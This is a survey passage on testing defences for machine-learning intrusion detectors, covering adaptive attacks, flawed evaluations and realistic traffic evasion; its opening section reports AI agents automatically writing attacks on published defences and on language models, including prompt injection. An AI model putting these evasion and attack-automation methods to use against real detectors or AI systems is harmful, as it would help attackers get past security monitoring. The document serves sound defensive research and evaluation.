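### AI agents and the cost of an adaptive test

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. AI agents have since begun to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they do it, using 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that attacks the defence. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

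The agent that Carlini and colleagues built first gets the defended model to run, then makes it differentiable, attacks it with FGSM, and extends the attack to PGD. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 published defences to run and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11, so the full PGD attack broke 21% of the 51 defences. Language model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

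The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports higher success rates. A group of agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Current models are considerably more capable, so an agent would probably break more of these defences now.

Much of the difficulty came from getting old code to run. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Carlini and colleagues themselves could run the code for only 46 of 211 suitable papers, mostly because of old libraries and missing instructions. A researcher testing a new defence already has working code, so an agent could start at the second step.

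Other recent work automates attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed, programmed and tested new white-box attack algorithms, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that defences should at minimum be tested against this kind of automated search. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Its adaptive attack uses few queries, and some of the defences still protected against it.

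*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that simple algorithms such as PGD break most image defences with little computation, while automated attacks on language models need much more and still miss attacks that expert humans find. Neural intrusion detectors are closer to image classifiers in this respect, since they are small networks with a few dozen numerical inputs.

None of these agent studies tested an intrusion detector, but they show that cost is a weak excuse for leaving out an adaptive test. An agent's first attempt costs a few dollars, and success would prove that the defence is weak. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of robustness, because in 2025 most agent attempts on published code failed for unrelated reasons.

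### Signs that the attack failed

A defence can score well because it is strong or because the attack is weak. Several patterns in the results point to a weak attack. The first five come mainly from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and the others come from Tramèr and colleagues.

- **A single step beats many steps.** In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, FGSM did far more damage to the undefended network than PGD did.
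- **Transfer or query attacks beat white-box attacks.** Extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% under examples transferred from another model.
- **A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.** Every small change is also available to an attacker with a larger budget. The AMDS tests on UNSW-NB15 had this problem.
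- **Unlimited change does not bring complete success.** The ensemble with binary codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. With pixels between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a ten-class classifier should score about 10%.
- **Random changes find adversarial examples that gradients miss.** In the AMDS tests, random noise did far more damage to the plain vote than L-infinity PGD did. The two kinds of change may have differed in size, but the gap is large enough to investigate.
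- **An adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence.** Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, had an accuracy of 63% under attacks that ignored the blending and 57% under its designers' adaptive attack. Computing gradients through the blending reduced it to 43.9%, about the same as the 42.5% of the model without the defence. The adaptive attacks on AMDS, which caused hardly any extra errors, raise the same suspicion.
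- **Closely related attacks give very different results.** Two versions of PGD with different losses succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time against one screen. The designers' code had left out the sign operation, so the step size depended on a gradient that was often tiny.

The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that an attack worked. The screen that checks how logits respond to noise showed no clear signs, partly because its designers reported so few results, but it still failed completely.

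A more direct check is to test the attack on a model that is known to be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that retrains only the defended network's last layer, so that every test input has an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails to find these examples is too weak. The attack used in the original evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere found them for only 60% of inputs. The method doesn't depend on images, so researchers could also use it on neural intrusion detectors.

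### What carries over to network flows

The principles of adaptive attacks do not depend on the type of input. The warning signs therefore apply to flow records too, except that an attack restricted to some features may fail even with unlimited changes to them. Suppose an attacker can change only $a$ in the two-feature example, and the detector is the stricter one with the constant −1.8. The flow still scores 0.2 when $a$ is zero, so it always triggers an alarm. This protection comes from the fixed feature and would exist without any added defence. A researcher can separate its effect from the defence's by attacking the undefended detector under the same restrictions.

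The effects may be quite different in size on flow records, since results varied widely even between two kinds of images. The test for atypical values in the last hidden layer nearly doubled the change an attacker had to make to digits but had no effect on colour photographs. Flow records have far fewer inputs than either kind of image, so an attacker has fewer ways to fool a classifier and pass several screens at once. Layered defences could therefore help more on flows than on images, but this needs separate tests.

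The standard for failure also differs between image classification and intrusion detection. He et al. judged their combination of three detectors ineffective because the change needed to evade it, though 60% larger, was still invisible. Invisibility is irrelevant for a network flow, where the attacker needs the connection to keep working. If a defence raised the necessary change from 0.36 to 0.58 in scaled units, some attacks might become impractical. Showing this would require tests on real traffic, because distance in feature space alone is not enough to determine which changes are feasible.

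Tree ensembles also need separate evidence, because most of the image attacks above rely on gradients. BPDA works only if a smooth function approximates the step it replaces, which is difficult to arrange for hundreds of trees. However, *CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, cites earlier work in which attackers easily evaded tree ensembles using only the model's decisions. It describes the overall value of ensembles for robustness as unclear.

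Quirks of the data can mislead researchers in both image recognition and intrusion detection. One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner examined looked for unusual values in an image's least important principal components, and it worked on handwritten digits. They traced this to the edge pixels, which are almost always zero in real digits but slightly positive in adversarial ones. On colour photographs, the difference disappeared. A flow record can also have features that are nearly always zero in benign traffic, and a screen might catch almost every standard attack by checking only those features. An attacker who knew this would leave them at zero.

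## Tests of layered defences on intrusion detectors

Few researchers have attacked a complete layered defence on network flows. Le, Cho and colleagues (2026) did so in *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach*, testing a four-part defence on four kinds of model and two datasets. They advise against using the full defence by default because simpler versions often worked better.

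### A four-part defence on four kinds of model

The RT_IOT2022 dataset contains smart-device traffic with 83 features per flow, and Web_IDS23 contains web traffic with 85. Le and colleagues used 5% of each dataset for their main results. Their models are two tree ensembles, XGBoost and LightGBM, and two neural networks, TabNet and Residual MLP. TabNet learns which features to give most weight for each flow, and Residual MLP has shortcut connections that carry values past some of its layers.

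The defence works as follows:

1. Train five copies of the model: one on the original flows, one on median-filtered flows and three on flows with added noise. Then retrain all five on original flows mixed with adversarial examples.
2. At test time, apply a median filter over three neighbouring features, as in Zaman and Shahzad's pipeline.
3. Average the probabilities from the five copies.
4. If an isolation forest rates the flow as unusual, move the averaged probabilities closer together.

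Le and colleagues tested the defence against FGSM and PGD, with a limit of 0.15 standard deviations per feature, but not against Carlini-Wagner. They also tested it against four kinds of random change: two types of noise, setting features to their average value, and swapping the values of different features. The accuracy under attack in the table is an average over all six.

| Dataset and model | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
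|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT_IOT2022, XGBoost | 0.995 | 0.775 | 0.562 | 0.771 |
| RT_IOT2022, LightGBM | 0.995 | 0.777 | 0.451 | 0.770 |
| RT_IOT2022, Residual MLP | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.970 |
| RT_IOT2022, TabNet | 0.979 | 0.767 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Web_IDS23, XGBoost | 0.983 | 0.559 | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| Web_IDS23, LightGBM | 0.447 | 0.553 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| Web_IDS23, Residual MLP | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.760 | 0.861 |
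| Web_IDS23, TabNet | 0.887 | 0.542 | 0.483 | 0.531 |

The tree models gained most under gradient attacks. On RT_IOT2022, XGBoost's accuracy rose from about 0.28 to 0.765 under both FGSM and PGD, but its accuracy on clean traffic fell by 22 percentage points, and by 42 on Web_IDS23. Residual MLP improved under attack on both datasets and lost at most 1.5 points on clean traffic. TabNet got worse on RT_IOT2022 both with and without an attack.

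Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much traffic an attacker alters. For XGBoost on RT_IOT2022, the defence loses 0.220 on each clean flow and gains 0.209 on each altered one, so it raises overall accuracy only if the altered share $q$ satisfies

$$q > \frac{0.220}{0.220 + 0.209} \approx 0.51$$

The same calculation gives 76% for XGBoost on Web_IDS23, but 21% and 13% for Residual MLP on the two datasets. Accuracy weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, so an operator more concerned about missed attacks might accept a lower share. Even so, few networks would ever have half their flows altered.

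With the defence in place, the other three models, XGBoost, LightGBM and TabNet, all scored about 0.77 on RT_IOT2022, with or without an attack. Such close agreement between such different models is suspicious. It would occur if they gave nearly every flow the same label and about 77% of the flows belonged to that class. Several classes had F1 scores near zero, which is consistent with this explanation. Such models would be hard to fool because they largely ignore their input, but they would also be poor detectors.

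Le and colleagues warn that the robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, can hide a loss of accuracy. A detector that gave every flow the same label would have no gap. On RT_IOT2022, TabNet's gap shrank by 96%, from 0.068 to 0.003, although its accuracy fell both with and without the attack. Residual MLP, the most useful defended model, had the smallest reduction on that dataset, at 78%.

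LightGBM's improvement on Web_IDS23 is also doubtful. Undefended LightGBM classified only 44.7% of clean flows correctly, while XGBoost, a closely related method with the same main settings, reached 98.3%. The LightGBM baseline probably had a training problem that retraining partly fixed.

*TabularBench* (2024), which compares neural networks for tabular data, also found that results depended on the type of model. On the botnet dataset CTU, three of five networks kept over 94% accuracy under attack with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised the fourth network's accuracy under attack from 40.8% to 94.0%, but cut the fifth's clean accuracy from 96.0% to 0.2%. A defence tested only on one of the first three could have appeared to work even if it had no effect.

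### Why simpler versions worked better

When Le and colleagues tested the parts separately, adversarial training alone and the ensemble alone each beat the full defence for XGBoost and LightGBM on RT_IOT2022. The difference was largest for XGBoost on Web_IDS23, where it averaged about 0.92 under attack with adversarial training alone and 0.545 with the full defence. Adversarial training alone also preserved nearly all of XGBoost's clean accuracy. The training examples came from several types of attack, so some of the 0.92 may reflect overlap with the test attacks.

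The median filter caused most of the loss in accuracy. Turning it on lowered accuracy from about 0.99 to 0.78 on RT_IOT2022, and clean accuracy from about 0.98 to between 0.45 and 0.56 on Web_IDS23. These drops are large enough to explain nearly all of XGBoost's loss of clean accuracy.

Neighbouring pixels in an image usually show the same surface, but the order of features in a flow record is only a convention of the exporting software. Suppose a flow's standardised byte count is 1.8 and is listed between a packet count of 2.0 and a duration of −0.5. The median of the three is 1.8, so the filter leaves the byte count unchanged. If the exporter instead listed it between the duration and a flag count of −0.3, the filter would change it to −0.3, and the classifier would receive a below-average byte count for the same connection.

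Le and colleagues acknowledge that flow features have no natural neighbours and treat the filter as an optional heuristic. The way they trained the ensemble may have added to the damage, because only one of the five copies starts from filtered data, yet all five receive filtered flows at test time. This mismatch doesn't explain why Residual MLP lost so little with the same filter.

The isolation forest contributes nothing to accuracy, for a simpler reason. When it flags a flow, the defence replaces the averaged probability $p_c$ of each class with

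$$\tilde{p}_c = 0.6\,p_c + \frac{0.4}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. This multiplies every probability by the same factor and adds the same amount, so the most probable class stays the most probable. With three classes, for example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25. The step lowers the model's confidence but never changes a label, which would explain why accuracy hardly moved when Le and colleagues varied the mixing weight and the share of flows that the forest flags. It could help only if an operator acted on low confidence or on the flags themselves.

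### An adaptive attack that did little extra damage

Le and colleagues also ran a version of PGD designed for the whole defence, including the filter, the averaging and the confidence adjustment. They attacked Residual MLP using a differentiable approximation of the defended path, and XGBoost using transfer or black-box search. Defended accuracy fell only modestly below its level under standard attacks, with XGBoost's accuracy staying at about 0.77 on RT_IOT2022 and 0.54 to 0.55 on Web_IDS23.

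The XGBoost result is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that gives most flows the same label would be just as stable. The Residual MLP result is more encouraging, since that model still classified clean traffic well. However, the attack may have been too short. Le and colleagues list ten steps for PGD and say the step size is typically the budget divided by the number of steps, which here is 0.015. At that size, a feature reaches the full budget of 0.15 only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, and one reversed step leaves it at 0.12. For the adaptive version, they list no runs with more steps and no repeated starts.

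Transfer attacks and black-box search also have limits on tree models. A transferred example may fail because the substitute model has different weaknesses, so its failure is weak evidence of how easily a direct search could evade the trees. A direct search relies on changes in the model's output, but a tree's output is constant between split points.

The median filter makes the search even harder. If three neighbouring features are −0.5, 1.8 and 2.0, raising the 2.0 to 2.1 leaves their median at 1.8. An attack that estimates slopes by changing one feature at a time, as ZOO does, would often measure a slope of zero and make no progress. An attacker who changed neighbouring features together could still evade the detector. The filter can therefore stop this kind of search without making the detector much more robust.

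The adaptive test also compared only the undefended models with the full defence. It left out adversarial training alone, which had the best results on Web_IDS23 and which an operator would be more likely to choose.

### An attack that adapts its choice of features

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, use "adaptive" in a different sense. Their attack adapts its choice of features to the detector but does not take any particular defence into account. The attacker sends slightly altered traffic and monitors response time, processor and memory use, dropped packets and processing delay, without ever requesting a label or score from the detector. Statistical tests then identify the features whose changes coincide with shifts in these measurements.

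The attack targeted a single random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. It changed four features that the tests had identified: duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second. The forest's accuracy then fell from 99.25% to 48%, and its detection rate fell from 97% to 44%.

The attack doesn't need the detector's outputs, but it needs a lot of traffic, since the monitored series appear to run to 5,000 observations. It also seems to need more access than the paper's strict black-box setting implies. An outsider can measure response times, but processor and memory use are normally visible only from the machine running the detector.

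The accuracy figure overstates the evasion. At a detection rate of 44% and the reported precision of 48%, the forest raised about 48 false alarms for every 44 malicious flows it caught. With equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, it would have flagged nearly half the benign ones, so the attack must have altered benign traffic too.

The share of malicious flows also seems to differ between the two tests. Before the attack, precision and detection rate were both 97%, which is consistent with an accuracy of 99.25% only if about one flow in eight was malicious. The figures after the attack are consistent with each other only if about half the flows were malicious.

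The size of the changes is also unclear. Ennaji and colleagues give a strength of 0.15 standard deviations and mention 75 steps. If the changes accumulate over those steps, a feature could move by more than 11 standard deviations, which would hardly be small.

The attack was tested against only one defence, an isolation forest, which is the same kind of screen that Le and colleagues and Zaman and Shahzad used. It flagged 16% of the altered flows. If altered and unaltered flows were equally common, its precision of 54% implies that it also flagged about 14% of the unaltered ones, so it could barely distinguish between them. The training procedure probably contributed to this, because an isolation forest looks for rare points, and Ennaji and colleagues trained theirs on both benign and adversarial traffic, which makes adversarial flows less unusual.

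### Other attacks on hardened detectors

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMasquerade, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to make malicious traffic resemble benign traffic. The attack's only feedback is whether the traffic gets through. It succeeded more than 96.65% of the time across 80 scenarios and six detection systems, including some that had resisted earlier attacks in experiments or had formal robustness certificates. A certificate covers only changes within stated limits, so a successful attack that exceeds them does not contradict it.

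Because NetMasquerade learns from the final outcome, its results reflect every stage of the system under attack. The same approach could test a staged pipeline without knowledge of its parts, but it requires a detector that blocks traffic.

A hardened model can do much worse against attacks computed on it than against the replayed examples used in many two-phase studies. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) propose LARAR, a form of adversarial training that penalises large shifts in a network's inner layers. They tested it on UNSW-NB15 against FGSM and PGD, both with full access to the network, and against transferred examples.

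| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.942 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.153 |
| Existing adversarial training method | 0.949 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.383 |
| LARAR | 0.950 | 0.315 | 0.332 | 0.425 |

LARAR was the most accurate of the three under every attack, but it still misclassified about two thirds of flows under FGSM and PGD. The true error rate is probably higher, because PGD took only ten steps of 0.01. Those steps can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, while FGSM moves each feature by the full budget of 0.3, and PGD did less damage than FGSM to both hardened networks.

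LARAR also includes a screen that flags a flow if the shift in any layer is too large. The shift is defined by comparing an altered flow with its original, which a deployed detector would not have. The attacks in the table target the classifier and are not designed to evade the screen.

No outside team appears to have published an adaptive test of Roshan and Zafar's two-phase defence, AMDS or the defence by Le and colleagues. One reason may be that many researchers consider full knowledge of a detector unrealistic. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), for instance, states that outsiders rarely have such access and uses ensemble adversarial training only to resist black-box attacks. This fairly describes many attackers, but it doesn't establish how much protection would remain if details of the defence leaked.

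### How researchers tested the main defences

The table covers the main defences for intrusion detectors that combine several models or screen and clean inputs at test time.

| Defence | Attacks tested | What the attacks took into account | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roshan and Zafar | Carlini-Wagner | The network, apparently without the filter | Apparently none |
| Nguyen and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner | One of five models | None |
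| Awad and colleagues | Six, including Carlini-Wagner | An undefended substitute | None |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Five, including Carlini-Wagner | The detector without the filter | None |
| Alatawi | Eight, including two versions of Carlini-Wagner | An undefended substitute | None |
| Zhang and colleagues (TIKI-TAKA) | Five query attacks | The output of the complete vote | Partial: no attack tried to avoid the query detector |
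| Debicha and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | The detector without the screens | None |
| Olukola and Rahimi (AMDS) | Seven, including Carlini-Wagner | The full pipeline, in two extra attacks | Yes, but the attacks barely worked |
| Soltani and colleagues | FGSM, generated flows | Less than the full pipeline | None |
| Zaman and Shahzad | FGSM, ZOO | One model at a time | None |
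| Le and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, four random changes | The full pipeline, in one extra attack | Yes, on two of four models |
| Nasir and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, transfer | The hardened network without the screen | Partial |

Seven of the twelve studies include the Carlini-Wagner attack, but none clearly ran it against the complete defence. The two studies with a full adaptive test used other attacks.

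### What a sound test of a two-phase defence would contain

Training and cleaning can fail separately, so a researcher needs to compute attacks at several points in the system. In the two-feature example from the earlier sections, the original detector raises an alarm when $3a + 4b - 2$ is above 0. Suppose adversarial training changes the constant to −1.8, and a filter rounds each feature to the nearest quarter before classification. The malicious flow is at (0.6, 0.5).

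| Attack computed on | Altered flow | Size of change | Score after rounding | Result against the complete defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | (0.384, 0.212) | 0.36 | 0.7 | Caught |
| Hardened detector without the filter | (0.36, 0.18) | 0.40 | −0.05 | Evades |
| Complete defence | just below (0.375, 0.375) | 0.26 | −0.05 | Evades |

Someone who ran only the first attack would conclude that the defence works. Rounding helps the attacker with this flow but would make others harder to disguise, so a real test needs many flows and should report the distribution of required changes. A fourth attack, computed on an independently trained copy of the complete defence, would represent an attacker who knows the method but not the trained model.

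The test should also compare the defended detector with the undefended detector, the hardened detector without the filter, the original detector with the filter, and a trivial model that always chooses the largest class. All except the trivial model should operate at the same false-positive rate on clean traffic. The test should alter only malicious flows that were not used for training or setting thresholds, and count an evasion only when the final label is "benign".

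The Carlini-Wagner attack should target the filter and the detector together, handle rounding and randomness with the techniques described earlier, and run until its success rate stops rising. For PGD, the number of steps times the step size should be several times the budget, so that a feature can reverse direction and still reach its limit. With a budget of 0.3, 100 steps of 0.01 would be enough.

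A test has to attack every stage of a defence, even one with no usable gradient. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) combines a classifier and four screens into one function for its white-box test, but leaves out another screen that the attack could not differentiate, so the test does not measure how the complete defence would perform. *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) handles a similar obstacle more convincingly. Its screen uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient, and a simple PGD attack on all the models together did not get past it. The reported detection performance was 96.54% on handwritten digits. The paper therefore also tests an attacker who replaces the nearest-neighbour step with the smooth objective of moving the input's internal features towards the centre of the target class.

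For tree ensembles, the researcher can run several query attacks on the complete pipeline and report how often they succeed at different query limits. If the forest is small enough, a constraint solver can find the exact smallest successful change, and the researcher can measure how far the query attacks were from that minimum.

Results should also count a flow as evaded if any of the attacks disguises it, because an attacker can choose which one to use. Averaging over attacks can understate how often such an attacker succeeds. Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble had an average attack success rate of 0.03, but ZOO alone succeeded 27% of the time, so an attacker who could pick the best method for each flow would succeed at least that often. The average that Le and colleagues report has a similar problem, because four of their six attacks are random changes.

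The number of flows in a test limits how low an evasion rate it can establish. If none of $n$ independent adversarial flows evades detection, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Olukola and Rahimi used 500 flows for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so even if none had evaded detection, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.6%. Near-duplicate flows from the same attack session increase the uncertainty because they carry less information than independent ones.

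Researchers should repeat training with different random seeds and report a separate margin of error for each attack. Olukola and Rahimi give an interval of 74.1% to 92.5% for the overall accuracy of AMDS, but they attribute its width to differences between attacks, so readers can infer little from it about the uncertainty for any one attack. Publishing the adversarial flows and the trained models would let other researchers check the results and continue the attack from where the original study stopped.

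## From altered feature values to working traffic

The Carlini-Wagner attack returns a list of feature values, but an attacker can only send packets, from which a flow exporter computes the features. An altered record is a threat only if some sequence of packets would produce it and still achieve the attacker's goal. The Carlini-Wagner objective includes neither condition. Its tanh step keeps each feature within its own limits, but the optimiser changes the features as if they were independent.

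### Three features that contradict one another

Suppose a detector divides a flow's duration by 100 seconds, its packet count by 1,000 and its packet rate by 100 packets per second to get the scaled values $d$, $n$ and $r$. It raises an alarm when the score $n - d - r + 0.16$ is above 0. A malicious flow that sends 200 packets in 10 seconds, or 20 per second, scores 0.06.

The three weights are equal in size, so the smallest L2 change moves each feature by 0.02. The duration rises to 12 seconds, the count falls to 180 packets and the rate rises to 22 packets per second. The score is now 0 and the record passes. But 180 packets in 12 seconds is 15 packets per second, not 22, so no flow can produce this record.

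A researcher might try to repair the record by keeping two of the values and recalculating the third.

| Values kept | Recalculated value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and count | 15 packets per second | 0.070 |
| Duration and rate | 264 packets | 0.084 |
| Count and rate | 8.2 seconds | 0.038 |

All three repaired flows trigger an alarm, and two score higher than the original flow. The evasion worked only because the values contradicted one another.

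A constrained search calculates the rate from the other two features at every step. If the attack needs all 200 packets, the nearest evasion is to send them in 6.86 seconds, at about 29 per second. This change has a length of 0.097, nearly three times that of the impossible change (0.035). It also shortens the flow, whereas the unconstrained attack lengthened it. An attacker who can only delay packets, by up to 20% of the duration, cannot evade this detector, because the score rises from 0.060 to 0.073 as the flow stretches from 10 to 12 seconds.

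### Impossible records and harmless ones

Real flow records contain many more such relations. Packet and byte counts are whole numbers, and the shortest gap between packets cannot exceed the longest. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* adds that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some flow collectors cap the duration of a flow.

Protocol fields are even stricter. Researchers usually encode the protocol in NSL-KDD as three fields, for TCP, UDP and ICMP, with exactly one set to 1 and the others to 0. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* ran FGSM on this dataset with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and no clipping, which lowered a neural network's detection rate from 75% to 25%. FGSM moved every feature by 0.1, leaving the protocol fields with values such as 0.1 and 0.9. Without correction, none of the altered records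 could have come from a real connection.

An altered record can describe possible traffic and still be useless to the attacker. *SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) gives the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The original flow has gaps of 20 to 30 seconds between packets, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. Three altered records of this flow might all fool a classifier. The first, with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds, still describes a working attack. In the second, the gaps are 18 to 32 seconds, so the server closes the connection before the attack has its effect. The third is impossible because its minimum gap is 26 seconds and its maximum is 24.

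Vitorino and colleagues say altered traffic has "validity" if it follows the rules of network traffic and "coherence" if it fits the character of the particular attack. In their table of 26 evasion methods, they mark only five as potentially able to respect such constraints. Carlini-Wagner, FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, ZOO and HopSkipJump are among the other 21. JSMA is one of the five because it changes few features, but Vitorino and colleagues expect it to produce realistic flows only occasionally and by chance.

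### Searching over records or over packets

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, separate two ways of building the constraints into an attack. A constrained feature-space attack still edits the record $x$, but only within the set $X_\Omega$ of records that satisfy the known rules:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x' - x\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x') = t \ \text{ and } \ x' \in X_\Omega$$

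A problem-space attack edits the traffic itself. Let $p$ be the original packets, $T$ a sequence of permitted changes to them, and $\varphi$ the exporter that turns packets into features:

$$\min_{T}\ |T| \quad \text{such that} \quad C\big(\varphi(T(p))\big) = t \ \text{ and } \ T(p) \text{ satisfies } \gamma$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of changes, and $\gamma$ stands for conditions such as keeping the attack functional. The features come from actual packets, so they cannot contradict one another. But $\varphi$ usually has no gradient and no inverse, so the attacker cannot run Carlini-Wagner on it directly or work backwards from a desired record to the packets.

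*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* ranks attacks that work only on feature values among the least realistic, because the attacker would have to take over the component that extracts the features. Its survey of attacks published up to March 2021 has 38 entries, five of which manipulate traffic.

### What filtering after the attack measures

The simplest way to account for constraints is to run an ordinary attack and discard the impossible results. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven attacks on NSL-KDD. Up to 80.3% of an attack's adversarial examples were invalid. Filtering them out reduced what they call the severity of most attacks by 52% to almost 100%.

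Carlini-Wagner produced the smallest share of invalid examples, probably because its changes are small and the filter rounds fields that should be 0 or 1 before checking them. For example, a protocol field that the attack moved from 1 to 0.97 becomes 1 again, and the record passes.

The 80.3% could be too low or too high. The filter checks that each record has one protocol and that its service and flag fit that protocol, but it does not check whether numerical features agree with one another, so it would accept a contradiction like the one between duration, count and rate. The published algorithm also "casts" the binary fields to integers, which in many programming languages cuts off the fraction and turns 0.97 into 0. If the code did this instead of rounding, it rejected records that differed only slightly from valid ones.

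Even a perfect filter would not measure how robust a detector is. In the three-feature example, the filter would discard the only adversarial example and the attack would be counted as a failure, although a valid evasion exists at 6.86 seconds. Grini and colleagues found no valid examples when they ran FGSM, PGD, BIM or DeepFool on a convolutional network, and suggest that more complex models resist constrained attacks better. But none of these attacks is designed to search for valid examples, so finding none is weak evidence of resistance.

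Attacks that include constraints in the search can succeed far more often. Zolbayar (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, trained a generative network to produce flows that evade detection and obey the constraints of network traffic. Average success rates against two neural detectors were 99% with full knowledge of the detector, 85% in a black-box setting and 70% in a more restricted black-box setting. Counting impossible records therefore overstates what attackers can do, but filtering them out after an unconstrained search can understate it, because that search may miss possible records that evade detection.

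### Results from attacks on traffic

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* describes two earlier attacks that changed the traffic itself. In one, the attacker altered packet payloads while knowing only some of the features and having no access to the detector, and detection fell from 99.9% to 70%. In the other, a reinforcement-learning agent added redundant data to botnet packets and evaded a flow-based detector in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. The second attack is less realistic because it needs feedback from the detector.

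PANTS, presented in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024), combines the two kinds of search. It first runs a conventional attack, either PGD or ZOO, to generate adversarial feature values. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas or proves that none exist. The formulas describe how the features depend on the packets, what the attacker can change and what would damage the connection. The solver rarely has to reproduce every generated value, since a few of the most influential ones may be enough to change the label. Finally, PANTS recomputes the features from the solver's packets and checks that the classifier still mislabels them.

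In the main tests, an attacker at one end of the connection could delay a flow by up to 20% of its duration, inject up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of existing packets. A weaker attacker on the network path could only delay packets. PANTS succeeded on 35.3% of flows in the median test. Amoeba, which uses reinforcement learning to find its changes, succeeded on 19.6%, and BAP, which trains a network to alter each packet separately, succeeded on 10.3%.

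Success rates varied widely around the median. When the attacker controlled one end of the connection and the classifier identified applications, PANTS succeeded 81% of the time against a simple neural network and 99.8% against a transformer. PANTS was tested on classifiers of applications, VPN traffic and video quality, so these figures do not carry over to intrusion detectors. The closest result for detectors comes from NetMasquerade, which also manipulates traffic and nearly always succeeded. Realistic constraints make evasion harder but do not reliably prevent it.

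### Training against the wrong changes

Unrealistic examples can also mislead a defence. Adversarial training on the impossible record in the three-feature example would teach the detector to recognise longer flows with fewer packets, but the working evasion is a shorter flow with the same number of packets. Vitorino and colleagues warn that training on unrealistic flows can amount to accidental poisoning, because the model learns patterns that never occur in real traffic.

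Jin and Apostolaki tested this by adding adversarial examples to the training data over several rounds. Examples from PGD alone, which need not match any packets, did not make the classifiers more robust. Standard adversarial training with PGD did help, but lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic. With examples from PANTS, robustness improved by 52.7% on average when the retrained classifiers were attacked afresh with PANTS, Amoeba and BAP, though the attacks still succeeded on some flows. Accuracy changed little in most cases.

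The botnet experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained detectors on PGD examples, none of which satisfied the known constraints, and on examples from FENCE, a gradient attack that adjusts related features together. All the FENCE examples satisfied the constraints. The table gives the share of FENCE-altered botnet flows each detector caught and its AUC on clean data.

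| Botnet | Caught, no hardening | Caught, PGD or FENCE hardening | Clean AUC, no hardening | Clean AUC, PGD hardening | Clean AUC, FENCE hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 63.5 | 63.5 | 59.6 |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 80.0 | 78.8 | 71.9 |

Training on impossible records worked as well as training on realistic ones, and reduced performance on unaltered traffic less. The perfect scores warrant some caution because a detector that flagged every flow would also catch all the altered ones. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it cannot rule out a rise in false alarms.

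Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the result by comparing the directions in which the attacks change feature values. PGD and FENCE moved botnet flows in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In their malware experiments, the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved examples in different directions, and training on the unrealistic examples gave little or no protection against the realistic ones. The two changes in the three-feature example have a similarity of only 0.36, so there is less reason to expect training on one to protect against the other.

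A researcher can therefore train on unrealistic examples if tests with realistic ones confirm that they help. The main reason to use unrealistic examples is that they are faster to generate, but the time saved was modest for network flows, where the realistic attack, FENCE, took 0.95 seconds per example and PGD took 0.12. For malware, the realistic attack was more than 20,000 times slower than PGD.

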